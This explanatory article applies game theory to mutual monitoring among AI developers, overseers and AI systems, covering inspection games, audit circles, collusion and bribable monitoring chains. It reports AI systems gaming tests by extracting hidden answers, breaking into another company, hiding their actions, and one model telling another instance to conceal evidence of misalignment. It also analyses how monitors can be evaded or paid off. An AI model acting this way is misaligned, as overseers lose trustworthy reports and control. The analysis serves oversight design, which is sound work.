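# Mutual monitoring between AI developers, overseers and AI systems without an independent arbiter

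## Three parties that watch one another, with nobody above them

Mutual monitoring is an arrangement in which several parties check one another's conduct and nobody has authority over them to settle disputes or punish cheating. Much of the theory comes from work on arms inspections, policing, taxation and auditing. It is now relevant to artificial intelligence (AI) too, because the companies that build the most capable systems run many of the safety tests themselves, choose which outsiders may examine the systems, and use AI to do much of the checking. The question is whether such an arrangement can be stable, meaning that no party, and no pair of parties able to make a side deal, gains by departing from it.

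The first party is the developer, the company that trains and deploys an AI system. The second is the overseer, whoever has the job of checking the developer or its AI. This can be an internal safety team, an outside evaluator the developer invites, a rival company, or a second AI model that reads the first one's output. The third is the AI system itself, which now often works as an agent, carrying out long tasks on its own.

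### What each party sees, and what it gains by cheating

The developer sees the most. It holds the training data, the logs of what its systems did, and the chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers. This access helps only to the extent that the chain of thought reflects what the model is doing. In OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), the company and the evaluator Apollo Research counted "covert actions", meaning deliberate withholding or distortion of information that mattered to the task. Teaching the model o3 to reason about a written rule against scheming before it acted cut the rate of covert actions from 13% to 0.4%. OpenAI added that the results depend on being able to read and trust the model's reasoning, and that they may look better than they should because models are increasingly able to recognise a test.

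An AI sees the instructions, files and tools for its current task, and often enough clues to tell a test from real use. An AI that does a company's engineering work also reads code and messages that outsiders never see, so it could in principle report on its developer. It can also make itself look more capable by cheating on tests. In June 2026, METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, tested OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and caught it exploiting flaws in the tests, in one case by extracting hidden source code that gave away the expected answer (METR 2026). METR measures the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. The result was about 11 hours when cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted as success.

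*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) treats a model as having an incentive towards some conduct when its training signal makes that conduct more likely. References to an AI "gaining" can be read in that sense throughout, and need not imply that the AI has an inner life.

The overseer sees what the developer chooses to share. OpenAI gave METR access to GPT-5.6 Sol and a version of it without guardrails, along with the raw chain of thought and written answers to a questionnaire. After OpenAI's agents broke into the software company Hugging Face in July 2026, two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit got six days on site, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material to review that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they rated significantly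 worse than a human researcher's.

An internal safety team sees more than that, but its members also risk more. That autumn OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, two of whom had helped to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the company accused the three of mishandling sensitive information, while they said it had punished them for speaking out or for working with outside researchers. Whichever account is right, their former colleagues now know that contact with outsiders can lead to a dispute over their jobs.

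Every party benefits from being lax. A developer that hides a bad result ships sooner. An overseer that does not look closely saves work and stays on good terms with the company that pays its salary or decides on its future access.

### Why an invited evaluator is not an arbiter

An arbiter is a party outside the group, such as a court, that can settle disputes and certify a result or punish cheating. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the state's attorney general describing the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". OpenAI cannot veto a judgment in that case. But a court acts late, after problems have come to light, and does not certify beforehand that a model is safe.

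An evaluator that the developer chooses and pays has none of an arbiter's powers. The developer can decline to hire it again, it works from what the developer shows it, and its verdict binds nobody. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes third-party assessments as evaluations in which experts invited by the company confirm safety claims or add evidence to them. That evidence can be valuable, but one side has commissioned it. METR acknowledged that, for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so the public should not read the evaluation as robust formal oversight. METR also said that OpenAI's review had changed none of its conclusions.

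A company can keep considerable control over outside assessors even when it pays them no fee. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, of November 2026, named four organisations that would work inside the company: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce, a nonprofit, describes its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. It takes no payment beyond computing costs, equipment and desk space, but OpenAI approves the staff, rules on each request for further access, may ask for redactions, and bars publication of results about models that it uses only internally. Disputes can go up to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce calls that committee independent, but it belongs to the foundation's own board, so disputes cannot be appealed outside OpenAI's structure.

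Critics added that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo's team must also involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

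These evaluators do have a right to describe the limits they work under, which Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "meta-transparency". Under terms quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo may not publish what an employee says unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may say so. On 4 December 2026, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported Apollo's complaint that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, perhaps too far for Apollo to reach a finding. Such a complaint has force only if somebody who hears it can impose consequences on OpenAI.

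### Where does the chain of monitors end?

The Roman poet Juvenal, writing about husbands who set guards over their wives, asked who would guard the guards. Hurwicz (2007) explained in his Nobel lecture in economics, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, that if guards are untrustworthy, they need a second level of guards, who need a third, and a society would run out of guards long before the series ended. The same problem can arise with AI. A second model reads the agent's output, a safety team checks that model, an invited evaluator checks the safety team, and someone ought to check the evaluator.

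Hurwicz did not think the regress was fatal. Some people, whom he called "intervenors", follow the rules out of conviction and have enough standing to make others follow them. Voters can remove officials who supervise badly, though that power makes the electorate a kind of arbiter. He also briefly suggested that guards could stand in a circle, each watching another. *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains* (Strulovici, 2021) is more pessimistic. It proves that a chain of purely self-interested monitors who can bribe their neighbours fails unless rewards or punishments can grow without limit.

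### One encounter: the inspection game

Both arguments start from a simpler problem in which one party, the violator, may break a rule and another, the overseer, may check. The violator could be an AI tempted by a forbidden shortcut or a developer tempted to skip a test it has promised to run. By breaking the rule, the violator gains 2 if the overseer doesn't check and loses 8 if the overseer does. Checking lowers the overseer's payoff by 1 but averts a loss of 10 if the rule is broken. Each cell gives the violator's payoff, then the overseer's.

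| | Overseer checks | Overseer does not check |
|---|---|---|
| **Violate** | −8, −1 | 2, −10 |
| **Comply** | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |

In the only Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither side gains by changing alone, the overseer chooses at random whether to check and the other party chooses at random whether to violate the rules. If the overseer always checked, the other party would never violate them and the checks would be wasted, but if the overseer never checked, the other party could violate them without penalty.

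Let *q* be the probability of a check. Violating yields an average of 2(1 − *q*) − 8*q*, or 2 − 10*q*, and complying yields 0, so the two are equal at *q* = 0.2. Let *v* be the probability of a violation. The overseer loses 1 by checking and an average of 10*v* by not checking, so the two losses are equal at *v* = 0.1. The overseer therefore checks 20% of the time, and the other party violates 10% of the time.

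If the penalty is raised so that a violator who is checked loses 18, violating yields 2 − 20*q*, and the overseer's rate of checking falls to 10%. The violation rate stays at 10% because it depends only on the overseer's costs and stakes, which have not changed. Unchecked violations therefore rise from 8% of encounters to 9%. Spengler credits the general result to the political scientist George Tsebelis, who was arguing against the older view that stiffer penalties reduce crime.

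The overseer's own payoffs do change the violation rate. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) derives a general formula in which the rate equals the cost of a check divided by the reward for a catch. Halving the cost of checking lowers the rate from 10% to 5%. If the overseer feels only 2 of the 10 units of harm, the rate rises to 50%, and a hired evaluator may well be in that position. The paradox also weakens if part of the fine goes to the overseer, because a heavier penalty then gives it more reason to check.

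The prediction that penalties do nothing is too strong. Agarwal and colleagues cite laboratory experiments in which inspectors checked less when punishments rose, but offenders also responded to the punishment more than they would in equilibrium. Ishikawa and Fontanari simulated finite populations whose members copy more successful peers. Both heavy and light penalties eliminated violations, while moderate penalties worked least well. When inspectors were extremely scarce, the size of the penalty made no difference.

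In Agarwal and colleagues' model of AI training, a "solver" answers questions and an "auditor" decides whether to inspect. Here too, a larger penalty for the solver lowers the equilibrium rate of audits. They propose a controller that keeps adjusting the rewards of both, which cut false answers on programming benchmarks by as much as 52%. But the controller serves a principal with authority over the solver and the auditor, and mutual monitoring without an independent arbiter has no such principal.

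Hurwicz pointed out that a Nash equilibrium covers only the moves that the rules list, and a player may do better with an illegal one. The table above does not include tampering with the record, but KJZZ reported that in the summer of 2026 OpenAI's agents tried to hide what they had done.

### Many encounters, private evidence and side deals

Developers and overseers usually interact more than once, which changes their incentives. Suppose two parties are supposed to monitor each other. If both do, each scores 3. If only one does, it scores 0 and the party that shirks scores 5. If both shirk, each scores 1. In a single round, shirking scores higher whatever the other party does (5 beats 3, and 1 beats 0), so both shirk and end up with 1.

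Suppose the game has no known last round, and each party monitors until the other shirks, then shirks in every later round. The discount factor, *δ*, is the weight between 0 and 1 that a party gives to the next round relative to this one. Shirking gains a party 2 now (5 instead of 3) and loses it 2 in every later round (1 instead of 3). Those later losses have a present value of 2*δ*/(1 − *δ*). A party therefore does at least as well by continuing to monitor if 2*δ*/(1 − *δ*) ≥ 2, which means *δ* ≥ 0.5.

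That calculation includes no arbiter, and the only punishment is the loss of future cooperation. Real enforcement may work partly this way. Cason and Gangadharan (2006) describe a model by the economist Winston Harrington in which a firm can have reason to comply even when compliance costs more in a given period than the expected penalty, because the agency adjusts its inspections to the firm's record. A discount factor above 0.5 makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. Two parties who expect each other to shirk will keep shirking, however patient they are. Cooperation also breaks down if the parties know which round is last, because they have no future cooperation to lose in that round, and so none to protect in the round before it.

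The calculation also assumes that shirking comes to light at once and that both sides agree it happened. Under private monitoring, each party sees only its own noisy evidence. An evaluator has a few transcripts, the developer has its internal logs, and the AI sees the task it is working on. Suppose two honest parties each have a 5% chance per round of wrongly concluding that the other has shirked, and a party that concludes this stops monitoring for good. After 20 rounds, the chance that both are still monitoring is about 13%. Gentler punishments only partly solve this, because a party that finds the other shirking cannot tell whether the other is cheating or punishing it for something it never did. And a party that trusts its partner will attribute bad evidence to noise, which weakens the threat of punishment.

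Collusion is a different failure because the monitor has seen the misconduct. The monitor and the monitored party hide it for their joint benefit, usually with a side payment, which is anything of value given to the monitor for its silence. In the inspection game, the overseer itself bore the loss of 10, so the pair could not profit from silence. Suppose instead that the public bears that loss and the overseer earns a bonus of 3 for reporting. A report leaves the violator 10 worse off, because it loses 8 instead of keeping 2, so any payment between 3 and 10 in return for silence benefits both. The payment could also take the form of renewed access, or leniency when the roles are reversed. AI systems have at least attempted the concealment. The incidents that OpenAI shared with METR included attempts by GPT-5.6 Sol to instruct another instance to conceal evidence of misalignment.

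These models have led to three positions. The first is that a circle of monitors can be self-enforcing, the second is that self-interest alone cannot sustain monitoring, and the third is that monitors can be paid to be accurate. They differ on five questions: whether monitors will collude with those they monitor, whether reputation restrains developers and overseers, whether insiders will report problems and anyone will act on their reports, whether extra monitors add independent checks, and whether an AI will still benefit from cooperating as it becomes more capable.

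## The case that a circle of monitors can enforce itself

Near the end of his lecture, Hurwicz described three guards and a treasure. Guard 1 watches the treasure, guard 2 watches guard 1, guard 3 watches guard 2, and guard 1 also watches guard 3. Every guard has a watcher, so the series of guards that worried Juvenal forms a circle and needs no fourth guard. Hurwicz added the condition that watching must make the watched guard truthful, but he did not explain what would make it do so.

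He did give an example, separate from the circle, in which self-interest was enough and none of his principled "intervenors" were needed. Members of an agency took bribes and gave a percentage to their supervisors, who passed a percentage further up. Higher judicial officials then set up a sting and prosecuted the corrupt members, which advanced the officials' own careers and protected them from blame. But those officials could have people arrested, which no guard in the circle can do.

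With AI, the treasure is whatever a system could damage, such as a company's code or its customers' data. The AI is guard 1, because it works directly with the treasure. The developer is guard 2, because it reads the AI's logs. The overseer is guard 3, because it checks whether the developer ran the tests it promised and reported what it found. The AI closes the circle by checking the overseer. Evaluators already hand much of their reading to AI agents, and an agent that did the reading could report whether the overseer had examined what it claimed to. Three rival developers could also form a circle, each testing the next one's models.

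Watching takes effort, though, and any guard in either circle might quietly stop. The case for the circle depends on the guards having a reason to keep watching.

### Punishing a skipped audit

In Levine and Modica's *Peer discipline and incentives within groups* (2016), that reason comes from further audits. Their model starts with an action that each member of a group takes once, such as running a promised safety test. The members then go through rounds of audits, arranged in a circle so that each one audits the neighbour on one side. In the first round, each auditor looks for signs that its neighbour took the agreed action, and in every later round, for signs that the neighbour carried out its previous audit. The signs are noisy and only the auditor sees them. If they are bad, the auditor punishes the neighbour.

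The rounds cannot have a fixed end, or auditing would unravel from the last round backwards, like cooperation in the earlier two-party game. Instead, the group agrees at an initial meeting on the probability that each round will be followed by another. This probability serves as the discount factor does in an ordinary repeated game. The members also need a random draw that none of them controls, such as a published lottery number. Levine and Modica add that the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, in her fieldwork on self-governing groups, also found it crucial that failure to punish is itself punishable.

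For the scheme to work, members must prefer the agreed action to cheating. Suppose cheating gains a member 2.5 and raises the chance of a bad signal from 10% to 60%. A punishment of 5 is then just large enough, because a 50-point rise in the chance of losing 5 cancels the gain. In general, auditors must be able to impose a punishment at least as large as the gain from cheating divided by the rise in the chance of a bad signal. If they can impose a punishment of 10, the first audit needs to happen only half the time, because doubling the punishment makes up for halving the chance of an audit.

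Members must also prefer auditing to skipping the audit. Suppose an auditor loses 1 unit of payoff by auditing and 10 units if punished, and that skipping the audit raises the chance of a bad signal in the next round by 0.5. Skipping saves 1 unit but adds an expected punishment of 0.5 × 10 = 5 units if another round takes place. These balance when the chance of another round is 0.2. In general, that chance must be at least the loss from auditing, as a share of the punishment, divided by the rise in the chance of a bad signal. The chance must also stay below 1, or the audits would never stop, so the loss as a share of the punishment (here 0.1) must be smaller than the rise in the chance of a bad signal (here 0.5).

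Members want as few audits as possible, because audits use resources and sometimes punish the innocent. The group therefore sets both probabilities at their minimum, 0.5 for the first round and 0.2 for each later one. This leaves a member exactly indifferent between auditing and skipping, but raising the second probability slightly makes the member strictly prefer auditing while adding few audits.

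What does this discipline cost? Let *G* be the required punishment, *c* the cost of an audit as a share of the available punishment, *s* the signal increase and *f* the false-alarm rate, which is 0.1 in every round. The expected cost to each member is

*G* × [*f* + *c* + *c*(*c* + *f*)/(*s* − *c*)] = 5 × [0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.2/0.4] = 1.25.

Adding up the rounds gives the same answer. In each round, a member loses 1 by auditing and another 1, on average, to mistaken punishment (10% of 10). The expected number of rounds is 0.5 + 0.1 + 0.02 and so on, or 0.625, so a member's expected total loss is 0.625 × 2 = 1.25. Nobody cheats in this equilibrium, so every punishment members actually receive is a mistake.

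The cost is sensitive to audit quality. In the table, one number changes at a time and the required punishment stays at 5.

| | Chance of each later round | Cost per member |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers as above | 20% | 1.25 |
| Skipped audits are harder to spot (signal increase 0.15, not 0.5) | 67% | 3.00 |
| Audits cost more (0.4 of the punishment, not 0.1) | 80% | 12.50 |
| Each punishment also costs other members as much as it costs its target | 20% | 1.88 |

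The second row is a worry for AI evaluation, where a superficial check and a thorough one can produce similar reports. The last row comes from an extension in which punishment harms bystanders, as it would if an overseer punished a developer by ending tests that others relied on. A fine paid to the other members would instead reduce the group's losses from discipline. The group will adopt the scheme only if the cooperation it protects is worth more than those losses.

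In the circle of developer, overseer and AI, the condition on audit costs is hardest to meet where the AI checks the overseer. The overseer audits the developer because it would be punished for not doing so. If its audit costs 1 and the signal increase is 0.5, that punishment must be greater than 2. A developer can retrain or withdraw an AI, and an overseer can publish damaging findings about a developer, but an AI has little means of punishing an overseer unless somebody acts on its report. A circle of rival developers fits the model better because Levine and Modica assume identical members. They say that without this assumption they have no clear theory of what the group would agree to.

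The members must also be unable to cancel the audits easily. Once everyone has taken the original action, no audit can change it, so all the members would gain by meeting to cancel the remaining rounds. If they expect to do this, the prospect of audits deters nobody. In the example, they will meet unless doing so lowers each member's payoff by at least 1.25 straight after the original action, and by at least 0.5 after any later round. Levine and Modica mention smashing everyone's phones at the end of the first meeting as an extreme way to make another meeting harder. The model requires at least three members because two who repeatedly audit each other can meet with almost no effort. A developer and an evaluator who works in its offices are in much the same position. They could make cancellation harder by publishing the audit schedule in advance, so that outsiders would notice a missing audit.

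In the model, an auditor chooses whether to audit, but punishment follows automatically once it sees a bad signal. The model therefore leaves out the temptation for two neighbours to agree to suppress a finding.

A self-enforcing circle can also enforce the wrong rule. Levine and Modica's own example is the police "code of silence", under which officers do not report each other's misconduct. Frank Serpico told New York's Knapp Commission in 1971 that an honest officer could not act against corruption without fear of "ridicule or reprisal from fellow officers". An officer who fails to shun an informer may face reprisals too, so the code has the same structure as the audits. A group that meets the conditions above can enforce a norm of burying bad test results just as it can enforce a norm of reporting them.

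### Why an enforcer would bother to punish

A group can sometimes manage without auditors if one act of cheating would set off many others. Game theorists have studied this in large communities whose members meet in random pairs and do not recognise one another. Under what they call a contagion strategy, anyone who meets a cheat starts cheating everyone else, and the breakdown spreads until nobody cooperates. Each member cooperates to avoid starting this spread. Kandori's *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (1992) showed that cooperation can survive even when each member knows only its own experience. Two years later, Glenn Ellison showed that sufficiently patient players can sustain it whatever the exact payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma they face.

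Contagion is a crude deterrent because it punishes everyone for one member's conduct, and a single mistake can start it. In *Sustaining Cooperation*, Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2020) ask when a group does better by giving one member the job of punishing. In the basic version of their model, several producers each choose how much effort to make. Effort benefits the group but burdens the producer who makes it. An enforcer then decides whether to punish any of the producers, which burdens the enforcer. Everyone sees what everyone else does, and the same group plays again in the next round.

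When the enforcer punishes a producer, it loses something and gains nothing in that round. It punishes anyway because it benefits from the producers' efforts, and those efforts depend on its record. If it punishes a producer who shirked, everyone returns to normal in the next round. If it lets the producer off, all the producers stop cooperating for good. The producers can therefore keep the enforcer doing its job, and the only power they need over it is the ability to stop cooperating.

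Suppose four producers each provide the enforcer with a benefit of 1 per round, and the discount factor is 0.8. Future cooperation is then worth 4 × 0.8/0.2 = 16 to the enforcer, so the threat of losing it can make the enforcer spend up to 16 on punishing a shirker. If each unit spent reduces the shirker's payoff by 2, the shirker faces a loss of up to 32.

The group can weaken its deterrent against shirking by adding a punishment of its own. Suppose the other three producers also withhold their efforts for one round while the shirker makes amends. The shirker then loses 0.8 × 3 = 2.4. The enforcer also loses 2.4, because it benefits from the same efforts, and so the most it is willing to spend falls to 13.6. The shirker's total loss is now 2 × 13.6 + 2.4 = 29.6, which is less than it would be without the group's punishment.

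The result reverses if the enforcer is ineffective. If each unit of its effort causes the shirker a loss of only 0.5, the enforcer alone can impose a loss of 8, while the combination imposes 0.5 × 13.6 + 2.4 = 9.2. Acemoglu and Wolitzky prove that relying on the enforcer alone is best whenever a unit of its effort always causes the shirker a loss of at least one unit, and that otherwise some group punishment can help. They also find that an enforcer is worth having when the group is large or patient, or when punishment is effective.

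For AI developers, this is an argument against a pact in which every company drops its safety commitments as soon as one company breaks them. Under such a pact, an evaluator that exposed a violation would end the arrangement that gives it work and access, so it would have good reason to stay silent. A better pact would confine the consequences to the violator if the evaluator reported the violation, and the other companies would drop their commitments only if it didn't.

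It would also be less fragile. If each party errs independently in 1% of rounds, the chance that a producer errs and starts a contagion is 1 in 100 per round. If the enforcer instead punishes the error and everyone moves on, a breakdown happens only when the enforcer also errs in responding, and the chance of both errors is 1 in 10,000.

Still, the argument requires the other developers to know when the evaluator has let somebody off, which is difficult because a suppressed finding leaves little trace. Acemoglu and Wolitzky show that enforcers remain useful under several kinds of private monitoring, including some in which people see only part of what others did, but people still have to adjust their cooperation when an enforcer fails. Terms that allow an evaluator to announce that a developer blocked a conclusion help because they make the evaluator's silence easier to interpret.

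The threat must also be credible. After an evaluator failed, the developers might prefer to hire a new one and carry on, and an evaluator that expected this would have less to fear. Acemoglu and Wolitzky cite earlier work that similarly objects that members would want to renegotiate once contagion had begun.

### Pooling private evidence

In the earlier example of two honest monitors with private evidence, cooperation usually broke down within 20 rounds because neither could tell cheating from a reaction to a false alarm. Communication can remove much of that confusion. Kandori and Matsushima (1998), in *Private Observation, Communication and Collusion*, constructed equilibria in which players voluntarily report what they have seen, and Olivier Compte published a related result that year. In both models, as Aoyagi (2005) describes them, players report publicly and simultaneously. Everyone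 then has the same list of reports and can tell from it whether a punishment is under way.

But a player might falsely accuse a rival in order to harm it, or keep quiet to avoid the losses it would suffer in a punishment phase. Kandori and Matsushima solve this by making each player's future payoff independent of its own report. The report affects only how the group treats others, so the reporter gains nothing by being dishonest.

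*On the Role of Public and Private Assessments in Security Information* (Naghizadeh and Liu, 2016) applies the theorem to companies that have agreed to tell one another about security breaches. A company benefits from what others disclose, but its own disclosures can damage its reputation and share price. Suppose there are five companies, and each gains 2 from every other company that discloses and loses 4 by disclosing. If all disclose, each gets 8 − 4 = 4. A company that concealed while the rest disclosed would get 8, so in a single round they all conceal and get nothing.

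Each company also uses outside evidence to judge privately whether each of the others is hiding something. Naghizadeh and Liu show that if the companies share these judgments after every round and are patient enough, they can sustain almost full disclosure without an outside monitor. AI safety is quite similar, since developers also hold embarrassing information about their own systems that would help rivals avoid the same failures.

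Pooling observers' reports can make weak evidence much stronger. Suppose each of four observers suspects an honest company 10% of the time and a dishonest one 60% of the time. If the group punishes a company only when at least two observers report a suspicion, it punishes an honest company about 5% of the time and a dishonest one about 82% of the time. These figures assume that the observers make their mistakes independently.

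The theorem needs more than two players, and its conditions on evidence are hard to meet with exactly three. For any pair of players, the remaining players must have enough evidence to detect cheating by one of the pair and to tell which of the two cheated. If the developer and the overseer accuse each other, the AI is the only remaining witness. If the AI and the developer are the suspects, the only remaining witness is the overseer, who relies on what the developer shares. With a second overseer or a rival developer in the group, no verdict would have to rest on a single witness.

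This solution to the problem of honest reporting leaves players indifferent between lying and telling the truth, because their payoffs do not depend on their reports. A small side payment could therefore persuade a player to lie. According to Naghizadeh and Liu, telling the truth can become strictly better than lying if the players' private signals are correlated, because the group can then compare each report with the others.

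Kandori and Matsushima were writing about collusion, as their title suggests. Their leading example is a group of firms trying to detect each other's secret price cuts, and they present their theorems as support for the conventional view that communication makes collusion easier. A forum where AI developers shared observations about each other's safety practices could support honest monitoring or collusion.

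Explicit communication is not always necessary. Miyagawa, Miyahara and Sekiguchi (2004) study players who decide in every round whether to pay to observe one another. They prove a folk theorem, which says that sufficiently patient players can sustain any outcome that gives each player more than the minimum the others could force on it. Their version holds without communication, however much observation costs.

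That seems to conflict with Levine and Modica's model, in which expensive audits make discipline impossible. The results differ because Levine and Modica fix the size of the punishment in advance, while a folk theorem allows players to be as patient as necessary. For a patient enough player, losing future cooperation outweighs any fixed cost of auditing. A developer that expects to be overtaken within a year or two does not value future cooperation that much.

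Folk theorems also leave the earlier problem of mutual shirking in place, since they usually allow many bad equilibria as well as good ones.

### The objection from large, noisy groups

In a large group with noisy evidence, the threat of future punishment can lose nearly all its force. *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (Pai, Roth and Ullman, 2018) quantifies this effect. A player who is tempted to cheat holds back only because others might notice and respond, and cheating barely raises the chance of a response when one player's conduct has little effect on what anyone observes.

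They measure the effect of one player's conduct on the signals with two quantities, *ε* and *γ*. Switching from honesty to cheating can multiply the probability of any observation by at most *e*^*ε*, plus or minus *γ*. Computer scientists use the same condition, called differential privacy, to guarantee that published statistics reveal little about any individual. If payoffs in each round run from 0 to 1 and the discount factor is *δ*, then in any equilibrium the most that a player could gain in a round by departing from its strategy is

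*δ*/(1 − *δ*) × (*ε* + *γ*).

When this number is close to zero, players behave almost as they would in a single encounter, where monitoring fails. Suppose members of a group of 10,000 learn only what a random sample of 10 did in each round. Then *ε* is 0 and *γ* is 10/10,000, or 0.001. With a discount factor of 0.9, the limit is 9 × 0.001 = 0.009, so no member will give up a gain of even 1% of the payoff range for the sake of the group. Edward Green and Hamid Sabourian had proved related results for limiting cases in 1980 and 1990.

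Contagion does badly in large groups for a different reason. Levine and Modica credit Ellison with observing that, in a large group with noise, a probability of punishment high enough to deter cheating leads very quickly to collapse. If each member has a 1% chance per round of wrongly concluding that somebody cheated, a group of three has a 97% chance of getting through a round without a false alarm, while a group of 100 has only a 37% chance.

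These results barely constrain a small group whose members can see each other clearly. If a group has three members and everyone learns what one randomly chosen member did, *γ* is 1/3 and the limit is 9 × 1/3 = 3. Payoffs only run from 0 to 1, so this limit rules nothing out. Only a handful of companies build the most capable AI systems, and a rival or an evaluator examines a particular company's model, not an industry average. The theorem does not show that such a group will cooperate, but it gives no reason to think the group can't.

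Large groups can also monitor themselves by having members watch particular neighbours instead of the whole group. In Levine and Modica's circle, an auditor can be as close to its neighbour in a group of a thousand as in a group of three. They apply the model to a common project in which every contribution costs the contributor 1 and the group shares the benefit equally. Their example can be worked through with the same audit numbers as before and a total benefit of 1.5 from each contribution. Without audits, no group of three or more would contribute, because each member would get back at most 0.5 for every 1 it spent. With audits and a punishment of at least 2, groups of any size can sustain full contributions.

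The number of members therefore matters less than the quality of their evidence, and a small group does not guarantee good evidence. Pai and colleagues derive their limit one player at a time, so it can apply in a group of three if one member's actions are as well hidden as they would be in a large group. Suppose a developer controls what the others see so tightly that cheating changes the probability of anything they might observe by at most one percentage point. At a discount factor of 0.9, the fear of future punishment could then deter it only from cheating that gains it less than 9% of its payoff range.

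## The case that self-interest alone cannot sustain monitoring

Levine and Modica's circle works because each auditor punishes its neighbour whenever the evidence looks bad. Economists have doubted for decades that a group will reliably punish its own members. Their early objection was about where the money goes when a group fines itself, not about bribery.

### Why a team needs somebody to take the money

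When several people's work goes into one result, each of them can slack and still collect a share. Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz argued in 1972 that firms exist to deal with this. One person watches the others, pays each a wage that makes proper effort worthwhile, and keeps whatever is left. A supervisor who slacks therefore earns less, so nobody needs to watch the supervisor.

Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, also wanted an outsider, but for a different reason. VoxEU's *Bengt Holmström and the black box of the firm* explains that the outsider's monitoring matters less than its claim on the leftover money.

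In a team of three, careful work might cost each member 2 and add 3 to the team's output. If all three are careful, output is 9. The members can see the total but not who contributed what. If output drops to 6, someone has slacked, but the team can't tell who, so it can deter slacking only by cutting everyone's pay by at least 2. Those cuts total at least 6, but output has fallen by only 3. If the team pays out everything it earns, at least one member loses less than 2, and that member does better by slacking.

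Lowering the cost of effort would solve the problem in this example, but not in general. *Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004) gives the full proof for members who can choose any level of effort. At the efficient level, the last bit of effort costs a member exactly as much as it adds to output. To deter every member from withholding that last bit, a team of *n* would have to cut total pay by *n* times the lost output. A team that shares out all its earnings can cut total pay only by the lost output, so it can deter every member only when *n* is 1.

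An outsider who can absorb the difference removes the problem. The outsider could pay each member 2.5 if output reaches 9 and nothing otherwise. A member who slacks would then save 2 but lose 2.5. When everyone works, the outsider keeps 1.5. It doesn't have to watch anyone, so shareholders who never visit the factory can fill this role.

But the outsider keeps all 6 if one member slacks, 4.5 more than it gets when everyone works. A careful member nets only 0.5 after the cost of working, so any secret payment between 0.5 and 4.5 would make both the outsider and a slacking member better off. Eswaran and Kotwal (1984) argued in *The Moral Hazard of Budget-Breaking* that this kind of temptation can make the whole arrangement implausible, and that this is a reason firms more often pay for active supervision. The outsider therefore needs a monitor too, which brings back Juvenal's regress.

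Another option, for teams whose members fear risk, is the "massacre" contract studied in *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams* (Rasmusen 1987), which punishes every member but one after a bad result. In the example, the team could fine two members 10 each and give the third 26, so that the payments add up to exactly the 6 available. If the third member is chosen at random, the average payment is still 2 each. The contract might therefore deter a member who dreads the fine from slacking, though a member who cares only about the average would slack anyway.

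A safe AI release is a team product in this sense. A monitoring model, a safety team and an invited evaluator all contribute to it, and after an accident nobody may be able to tell whose check failed. Fines that the three pay only to one another would be too weak. Holmstrom's problem largely goes away if an investigation can identify the culprit, because then only the culprit has to pay, but this requires the investigator to report what it finds.

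### A chain of monitors who can be bribed

Strulovici takes up that question in the chain theorem. The chain begins with a potential rule-breaker, such as an AI that might tamper with a test. Monitor 1, perhaps a second model, can investigate and accuse the AI. Monitor 2, perhaps the safety team, can then investigate whether monitor 1 had proof. If monitor 2 accuses monitor 1 of inventing the charge, monitor 3 investigates that accusation, and so on without a fixed end. In the basic version, the process stops when a monitor reports finding nothing.

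Four quantities matter:

- *R*ₙ is the reward that monitor *n* gets for making an accusation.
- *P*ₙ is the punishment that monitor *n* suffers if the next monitor accuses it.
- *c* is the cost of an investigation.
- *λ* is the probability that an investigation of a guilty party finds the proof.

Suppose monitor *n* has found proof against its neighbour, monitor *n* − 1. Reporting earns it *R*ₙ but exposes it to a false accusation by the next monitor, which happens with probability *α* and would lose it *P*ₙ. Silence saves the neighbour *P*ₙ₋₁. The pair therefore gains by burying the proof unless

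*R*ₙ ≥ *P*ₙ₋₁ + *αP*ₙ.

The reward for reporting must at least equal the punishment the neighbour would avoid if the monitor stayed silent, plus the monitor's expected punishment from a false accusation. If the neighbour faces a punishment of 10, and the monitor has a 25% chance of wrongly receiving a punishment of 12, the reward must be at least 10 + 3 = 13. With a reward of only 9, reporting is worth 9 − 3 = 6 to the monitor, so the neighbour can bribe it to stay silent with any amount between 6 and 10.

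A reward large enough to outweigh the bribe also tempts a monitor to invent charges. Khalil, Lawarrée and Yun (2008), in *Bribery vs. extortion*, found that rewards that stop a single supervisor from taking bribes also encourage it to extort money from people who have done nothing wrong. In their model, it can be best to tolerate some bribery, but never extortion.

In the chain, only the next monitor can deter a false charge. Let *β* be the probability that the next monitor investigates and reports honestly, and *δ* the probability that it makes an accusation whatever the truth. A monitor that invents a charge then suffers the punishment with probability *λβ* + *δ*. Unless inventing charges is to pay, the reward can be no larger than the expected punishment:

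*R*ₙ ≤ (*λβ* + *δ*)*P*ₙ.

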